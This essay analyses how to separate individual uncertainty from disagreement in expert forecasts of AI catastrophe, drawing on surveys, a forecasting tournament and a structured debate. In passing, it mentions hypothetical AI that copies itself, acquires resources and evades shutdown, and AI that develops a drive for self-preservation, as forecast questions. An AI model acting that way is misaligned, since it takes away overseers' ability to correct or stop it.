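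Researchers can ask each forecaster for a range around their probability and treat the probability itself as the uncertain quantity. Suppose the range around 20% implies a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the range around 0.12% implies one of 0.1 points. The average variance is then 12.5 and the variance of the means is 98.8, so disagreement is 89% of the total variance instead of 11%. If no ranges are available, researchers can at least report how many times larger one group's estimate is than the other's.

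### Choices that change the answer

The choice of scale affects the results even when every forecaster has given a full range. Suppose one forecaster thinks that AI will replace either 1% or 4% of jobs by some date, with equal probability, and another thinks that it will replace either 10% or 40%. In percentage points, the second forecaster is ten times as uncertain, with a standard deviation of 15 against 1.5, but on a logarithmic scale they are equally uncertain because each considers a fourfold range. The difference in spread therefore accounts for 26% of the squared Wasserstein distance between them in percentage points and none of it in logarithms. Under the law of total variance, the difference between their means accounts for 53% of the total variance in percentage points and 73% in logarithms.

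The best scale depends on the quantity and on what the forecast is for. Someone planning unemployment benefits cares about the number of jobs, so percentage points make sense. Logarithms suit quantities such as deaths, where forecasts run from thousands to billions, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, so they can't be used for a forecast of zero. Changing the units, such as from years to months, rescales the distances but doesn't affect the shares.

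Researchers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two forecasts and how to divide it into centre and spread. In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024), Resin, Wolffram and colleagues compare the central ranges of two forecasts, such as the middle 50% and the middle 90%. If one range lies entirely inside the other, they count the whole difference as spread. If neither contains the other, they count the distance the narrower range would have to slide to fit inside the wider one as a difference in centre. Applying their formulas to Farid and Grace gives very different shares from the earlier calculation.

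| Distance between Farid and Grace | Share due to spread |
|---|---|
| Cramér distance (squared gaps between cumulative probabilities), split by ranges | 23% |
| Squared Wasserstein distance, split by means and standard deviations | 36% |
| Average gap between matched quantiles, split by ranges | 56% |
| Squared Wasserstein distance, split by ranges | 79% |

The methods do agree on the simple cases, where they all attribute the whole difference between Erin and Farid to spread and the whole difference between Erin and Grace to centre. A finding that two experts differ in spread is therefore more reliable than a finding that spread explains 36% of their difference.

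For lopsided forecasts, the result also depends on the method. Ana and Cleo have the same median but different means, so the formula with means and standard deviations counts 100 of their squared distance of 457 as a difference in centre. Resin and colleagues' method counts none of it, because each of Ana's central ranges lies inside Cleo's.

Most studies collect only a few quantiles, so researchers have to fit a distribution to them before they can calculate a variance. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one limit. They ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so they have to infer the values below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile from the fitted distribution. They warn that their results may be less reliable in those ranges.

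If a forecaster gives 2040, 2050 and 2060 for these three quantiles, a bell curve through those dates has a variance of 220 and implies a 0.35% chance of a date after 2090. A Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, fits the dates equally well, but its variance is 416 and it implies a 3.1% chance. If the variance of the forecasters' means were also 220, the within-forecaster share would be 50% with bell curves and 65% with Laplace curves, even though the forecasters' answers were the same. *Measuring Uncertainty and Disagreement in the European Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Conflitti, 2012) avoids assuming any particular curve, but no method can recover the tails if forecasters never described them.

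Some surveys instead offer a set of intervals and ask people to divide 100% among them. The outermost intervals are open-ended, so researchers have to choose where they end. Cumings-Menon and colleagues make them the same width as the others. The choice of intervals can also influence the forecasts. Resin and colleagues reanalyse an experiment that randomly assigned people different sets of intervals for forecasting inflation. Moving the intervals upwards raised the forecasts. Doubling their width made the forecasts more spread out, and the change in spread accounted for 96% of the resulting difference from the baseline forecasts. Some apparent disagreement about uncertainty between two surveys could therefore come from differences in the intervals they offered.

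### What happens to spread when forecasts are combined

Published estimates usually combine many forecasts into one number, and the rule for combining them affects how much of the experts' uncertainty and disagreement remains. Five common rules give the following chances of catastrophe for Erin, Farid and Grace.

| Rule | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| Median of the probabilities | 9.7% |
| Average of the probabilities | 6.8% |
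| Average of the distributions after moving them to a common mean | 5.7% |
| Average of the quantiles | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.7% |

Averaging the probabilities gives the same answer as reading the chance from the pooled distribution, so the average reflects both uncertainty and disagreement. High estimates have the most influence on it. In the group divided between 20% and 0.12%, the average is about 10%, and it would still be about 10% if the sceptics lowered their estimate to 0.0012%.

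The median does not depend on how far the other estimates are from it. Erin could lower her estimate to one in a billion without changing the median. But in an evenly divided group, one new member can move the median from one camp's answer to the other's.

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. For 20% and 0.12%, the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. Very low estimates strongly affect the result. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the result would fall to 0.17%, and a single answer of 0% would make it zero.

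*Aggregating forecasts*, an online essay, describes a version by Satopää and colleagues that also raises the geometric mean to a power, which they fit to past data to correct a systematic bias in individual forecasts. This version had better Brier scores than the mean and the median. But the choice of power greatly affects forecasts of rare events. Squaring the odds in this example would turn 1.7% into 0.03%, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right power.

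These rules for combining probabilities use only each expert's probability, so the results would be the same if Farid's 9.7% came from a narrow curve with a higher centre. Averaging the quantiles uses each expert's whole curve. For Erin, Farid and Grace, it gives a bell curve whose mean (5.67) and standard deviation (2) are the averages of theirs. This curve is narrower than the pooled distribution, which has a standard deviation of 2.32, because it leaves out the variance that comes from disagreement.

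Whether to leave out the disagreement term depends on how accurate the individual ranges are. Knüppel and Krüger (2022), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, show that if individual forecasters' variances are right on average, the pool is too wide, and the disagreement term makes this worse. They recommend moving all the distributions to a common mean before averaging them, and this centred pool outperformed the ordinary one. It keeps the differences in spread, so Farid's wide curve still contributes a fat tail. But if AI experts are overconfident and their ranges are too narrow, the extra width from disagreement could help correct this.

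### The least a study must ask

A study can separate centre from spread only if each forecaster gives at least two numbers about the same quantity. Two quantiles are enough to determine a bell curve. A third shows whether the distribution is lopsided, and with quantiles further from the middle, less of the distribution has to be inferred from the fitted curve. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ask for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, which cover more of the distribution than Murphy and colleagues' three do. Even these leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most for a catastrophe with a probability of 1%, so researchers should ask about those outcomes directly.

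We can calculate a forecaster's median and standard deviation from two probabilities instead of two quantiles. Suppose we know only that Farid gives a 37% chance of more than a million deaths and a 10% chance of more than 800 million. On a bell curve, those thresholds are 0.33 and 1.3 standard deviations above his median, so they are 0.97 standard deviations apart. They are 2.9 steps apart on the logarithmic scale, so his standard deviation is 2.9/0.97, or about 3 steps, and his median is about 5 on that scale.

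The answers must also stay linked to the people who gave them. For Erin, Farid and Grace, the median 25% quantile forecast is 4, the median best guess is 5, and the median 75% quantile forecast is 7. Someone who saw only these medians would think that a typical expert's range extends twice as far above the best guess as below it. But all three experts have symmetric ranges, and the 4 comes from Erin while the 7 comes from Farid.

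## Surveys that ask for a single probability

Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask each person for one probability. The answers show how far apart people's best guesses are, but not how sure anyone is. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. The invitation didn't mention risk, most people were offered $50, and 15% responded.

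Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year deadline to the general version.

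| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

In the general version, the mean is three times the median because some people gave very high answers and nobody could answer below 0%. Half of the researchers gave 5% or less, so the other half averaged at least 27% to bring the overall mean to 16.2%. The width of the interquartile range also implies that at least a quarter of them gave 19% or more. It is accurate to say either that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 16% on average.

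### What the wording changed

The version about losing control of AI received higher answers on average than the general version, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

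Nearly all the respondents also answered another question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Since the same people answered both questions, a difference between samples can't explain the lower mean. Having to share out 100% may have discouraged very high answers.

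The format also affects the trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The five-outcome question gives some information about individual researchers' uncertainty. Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Many optimists and pessimists therefore considered the same outcomes possible but disagreed about how likely they were.

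Very low answers are harder to interpret. In one experiment, college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, replies in its methods *FAQ* that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This defends the median well but not any measure of disagreement in ratios, because two people who both wrote 0% could have estimates that differ a thousandfold.

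AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but was still describing the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the 2023 figures are best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the time. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried, but the questions differ, and a preference for slowing down doesn't imply any particular probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could favour a slowdown that someone who puts it at 20% opposes.

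### Three points instead of one

Grace and colleagues asked for more detail about dates. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10 years, 20 years, and either 40 or 50 years. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the distributions.

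The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that they could do so for every occupation. The two milestones are nearly the same, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. The answer format also affected forecasts for the task milestone. People who filled in years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those who filled in probabilities reached it after 34.

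In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed these answers and published the raw percentiles. The people who filled in years answered as follows.

| Milestone | Median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 7 to 50 years |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 20 to 200 years |

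We can use the table to compare uncertainty and disagreement roughly. For tasks, the median answer for 90% is ten times the median answer for 10%, and the middle 70% of best guesses cover a sevenfold range. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.39 for individual uncertainty and 0.41 for disagreement, so the two are about equal. For occupations, the standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.48, so disagreement is three times as large as individual uncertainty. The comparison is rough because the median answers for 10% and 90% may come from different people.

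It also leaves out disagreement about uncertainty, but Adamczewski has published the data and the fitted curves, so anyone could calculate it.

Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations, then separates uncertainty from disagreement in a different way. The median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts range from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. The "median expert" is a composite of the median probabilities for each year, and some of the spread arises because people answered differently worded questions. The spread is still more informative than the narrow band around the average curve in earlier charts, which shows only how precisely the researchers know the average. That band became narrower in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. A band containing 95% of the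 individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

The average also hides a split on the occupations question. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of curves is near zero and another is near 100%, so a pooled probability close to the middle describes neither group. The respondents may not have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for all tasks, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

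The fitted curves are less reliable for individuals than for the group. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points exactly, and Adamczewski judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In the worst cases, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% point. Replacing the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the group forecast. However, the width of a person's forecast depends on the 10% and 90% points, which the gamma distribution can miss badly, so a study of individual uncertainty should use the more flexible curves.

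### Who answers

The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, so its results could mainly reflect the views of people who worry about AI. There is good evidence that this isn't true of the median. AI Impacts reports that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. In the journal version, published in 2025 under the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the results. The mean is more vulnerable than the median. If one respondent in twenty had answered 50% instead of 5%, the mean would have risen by more than two percentage points, while the median would probably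 not have changed.

Other samples give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend a talk at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to an adapted version of the general extinction question was in the 40–60% range. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the researchers also changed the wording, offered answer ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of one group of forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 38% gave 10% or more.

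National security professionals were less worried than AI researchers. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, introduces a survey by the think tank IST. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people or more. In 2023, 58% of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. A stricter definition of harm can't explain the lower share among security professionals, because ten million deaths is a far lower threshold than extinction.

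### The safety leaders and their variance

Selection is strongest in a survey of people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5%, which was the AI researchers' median in 2023, to 95%.

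The standard deviation of the leaders' answers was 24 points, almost the same as the researchers' 23. The leaders disagreed less in relative terms, though. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, a 3.6-fold range, while the middle half of the researchers' answers must have covered at least a 4.8-fold range.

The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected dates account for about 6% of the variance in those estimates.

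The respondents' remarks included important details that a single probability leaves out. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and was more concerned about permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another thought that most of the risk came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

In the comments, titotal pointed out that surveying safety leaders selects for people who are worried and probably also for people who expect AGI soon. Another commenter agreed that the survey understates the variance and cited two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. A third commenter, Buck, objected that each range describes one person's beliefs,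 whereas the survey reports many people's medians.

Buck was right, and the other commenter accepted the correction and then made a better comparison. The middle half of the safety leaders' dates for a 50% chance of AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. For the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The milestones differ slightly, but the researchers' range is so much wider that it is good evidence that the summit survey understates disagreement in the wider field.

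The survey doesn't show whether the leaders were individually as uncertain as Kokotajlo. Of the 59 respondents, 48 also gave a date for a 25% chance. The median was 2030, compared with 2033 for a 50% chance. Those two dates describe only the early part of each person's range, while Kokotajlo's range is wide because of the late dates, which the survey didn't cover.

### Looking for the reasons

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts about the beliefs behind their views. Most were academic AI researchers, and about 10% of the people invited took part. The participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

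Field finds two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, humans can switch them off, and others overstate the risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. The evidence for the clusters is that answers to these statements correlate, but they would also correlate if people were spread evenly between the two views, so the correlations don't establish two separate camps. At least 20% of respondents must have held parts of both views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

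Many of the experts didn't know basic AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as self-preservation. Experts who were more familiar with AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

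Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. The data also fit the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried read more about safety. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, could account for part of the pattern, because their work makes them both knowledgeable and worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance.

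An experiment within the survey tested the unfamiliarity explanation more directly. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, three of which warned about advanced technology, and then showed them the statements again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey and reading one short passage is very different from knowing a subject well.

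Field analyzed agreement with statements, not probabilities, so even a strong result would not have explained why one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 30%. Researchers could get closer to an explanation by asking the same people for a probability, a range around it and the chance of each step in their reasoning, then checking which answers account for the gap.

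## A forecasting tournament and a structured debate

In most surveys, experts get a few minutes for each question and don't debate their answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave forecasters four months, people to argue with, and bonuses for good reasoning. The next year it held a smaller, more intensive debate among 22 people with sharply different views of AI risk. Forecasters in both projects still gave single probabilities, but each person gave many of them, along with written reasons, which makes it easier to see where they disagree.

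### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up its findings on biological risks, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear weapons and existential risk in general. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both in teams.

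Researchers can pay people for accuracy on a question about 2024, but they can't wait until 2100 to score long-range forecasts. For those, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other participants' forecasts and score well if they come close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, bonuses went to people who predicted others well and also wrote persuasive reasons. Researchers hope that careful forecasters end up near the truth, so that anyone trying to predict them has to think about the truth too. But participants may be able to score well just by knowing what such forecasters usually believe.

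The medians for AI were as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The ratio for extinction is smaller for later deadlines, as we would expect if the superforecasters thought the danger would come later. Their answers to another question support this reading. When they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The 0.225% differs from the 0.38% in the table because it comes from a separate survey of the participants.) Even then, their median was well below the 3% that the AI experts gave without that assumption.

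### Spread within the groups

The medians make each group look more united than it was. In the individual answers the institute published, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding answers of exactly zero, their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Estimates from fifteen specialists in existential risk in general were closer together, but still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

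The eightfold gap between the two medians is tiny compared with the range among the superforecasters. However, a range depends on the two most extreme people, and a logarithmic scale magnifies differences between tiny probabilities that would hardly affect a bet. On that scale, the AI experts disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100. Their answers for 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude, although most of them thought extinction by then was very unlikely and differed over how small the probability was.

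### One number in percentages, another in odds

An experiment the institute ran alongside the tournament suggests that some of those zeros mean little. The institute asked college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds of the form "1 in X". Their median, reported as one in 15 million in some accounts and one in 30 million in others, was about six orders of magnitude lower.

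The second group's version changed both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about this. One thought people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, and so give numbers in the usual range for each. Another thought the examples caused most of the difference between the groups, and proposed a replication in which the odds examples would be common events, such as a coin landing tails.

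Nobody repeated the experiment on the tournament's own participants. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but if the format changed experts' estimates by a factor of ten instead of a million, the effect would still be larger than the difference between the two groups' medians.

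The participants' background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. This could explain why so many people's estimates were a few per cent rather than a few tenths of a per cent. But everyone saw the same list, so it can't explain the gap between experts and superforecasters unless one group relied on it more.

### Worried about everything

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so the correlation suggests that something more general than knowledge of AI affects the estimates. It could be temperament, a habit of using larger numbers, or a reasonable belief that applies to all three dangers, such as a view about how well societies recover from disasters.

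The group medians fit this too. The institute notes that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measures the gap in percentage points. The relative gap was similar in both fields. The nuclear experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and for AI the ratio was 7.9. An explanation that concerns only AI would therefore not account for the gap on nuclear war.

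Selection may explain part of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19%). A commenter on the announcement suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project are also more open than most to unusual conclusions. The institute could test this by giving participants a personality questionnaire.

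### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither side changed its views much in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be surprising if people weighed evidence like ideal statisticians. They find it less surprising if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will embarrass them in their lifetime. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts would be.

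The first of these findings can be explained without bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 has no reason to make an extreme forecast for 2024. The second is better evidence of bias, because people who misjudge their opponents' opinions have probably not listened closely to them. It also weakens the support that another tournament result gives to low estimates. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but anyone who assumes that other people think as they do will predict the group well if their own view is near the middle, whether or not the middle is right.

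Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning was hard to remember, and that the team was "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. These complaints left open whether better conversations would have brought the two sides together, and the 2023 debate partly tested that.

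### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The clearest surprise in its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* is the speed of AI progress. The percentages below are the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
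|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together were about 65 times as likely according to the experts as according to the superforecasters. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view if the results were independent, but the same general progress in language models drove all of them. If we count them as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three. They are also evidence only about how quickly AI improves, and a forecaster who misjudged that could still be right about whether AI will kill anyone.

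Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Their success there may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid change.

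Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

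The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. This doesn't show that short-run and long-run forecasting skill are unrelated. Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, which most participants could get right without any insight into AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

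### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

For the 2023 debate the institute used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The researchers expected each of them to give a probability above 10%, and sought recommendations first from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

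The central question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This is much stricter than the tournament's definition of catastrophe, which required the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a set of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might divide them. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls.

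The median sceptic's estimate of the risk went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. The two groups still didn't overlap, since the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, rather than anything the sceptics had said.

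The researchers chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The gap remained after the debate, which is the interesting result. In a closing survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, and Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason for the disagreement. Summarising an argument requires only a fairly basic understanding of it, but the debate does rule out the simplest complaint about the tournament, that superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI.

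### Measuring how informative a question is

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned 33 of these into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no from participants' other estimates.

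A crux is useful to someone if they are unsure of the answer and the answer would change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call value of information. It starts from a standard way to score how unsure someone is about a yes-or-no event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. The value of information is the amount by which a person expects the score to fall when they learn the answer. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux, then

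value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty score is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she knew the answer. The difference is about 2% of her initial uncertainty, whereas learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. For the median concerned participant, the best single question resolving by 2030 achieved a reduction of about this size.

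Dividing by the starting uncertainty matters when the groups' forecasts are so far apart. Someone at 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove, so no question can score highly for them in absolute terms. They also can't expect to change their mind much, since a consistent person at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to later moving above 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study of conditional trees also measured questions by their value of information. The institute says it used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk. Each branch is a possible answer to a question, and later questions assume the answers before them. The 2023 debate considered cruxes from this project but asked about each one separately, so its results don't show how much uncertainty the cruxes would remove together. Two questions that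 each remove 5% of someone's uncertainty might remove nearly 10% together, or only about 5% if the second mostly repeats the first.

### How much the near-term questions explained

If the two sides disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030, their forecasts should converge once the 2030 outcomes are known. The table gives each group's median for five of the questions, all with a 2030 deadline except the one about growth.

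| Event | Chance of a yes (concerned, sceptical) | Concerned estimate of catastrophe (if yes, if no) | Sceptical estimate (if yes, if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 43%, 2% | 26%, 19.8% | 0.5%, 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
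| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

The first question was expected to narrow the gap between opponents the most. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts on this question into a 22% chance of a yes. A yes would widen the pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Weighting these gaps by their probabilities gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the paper's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

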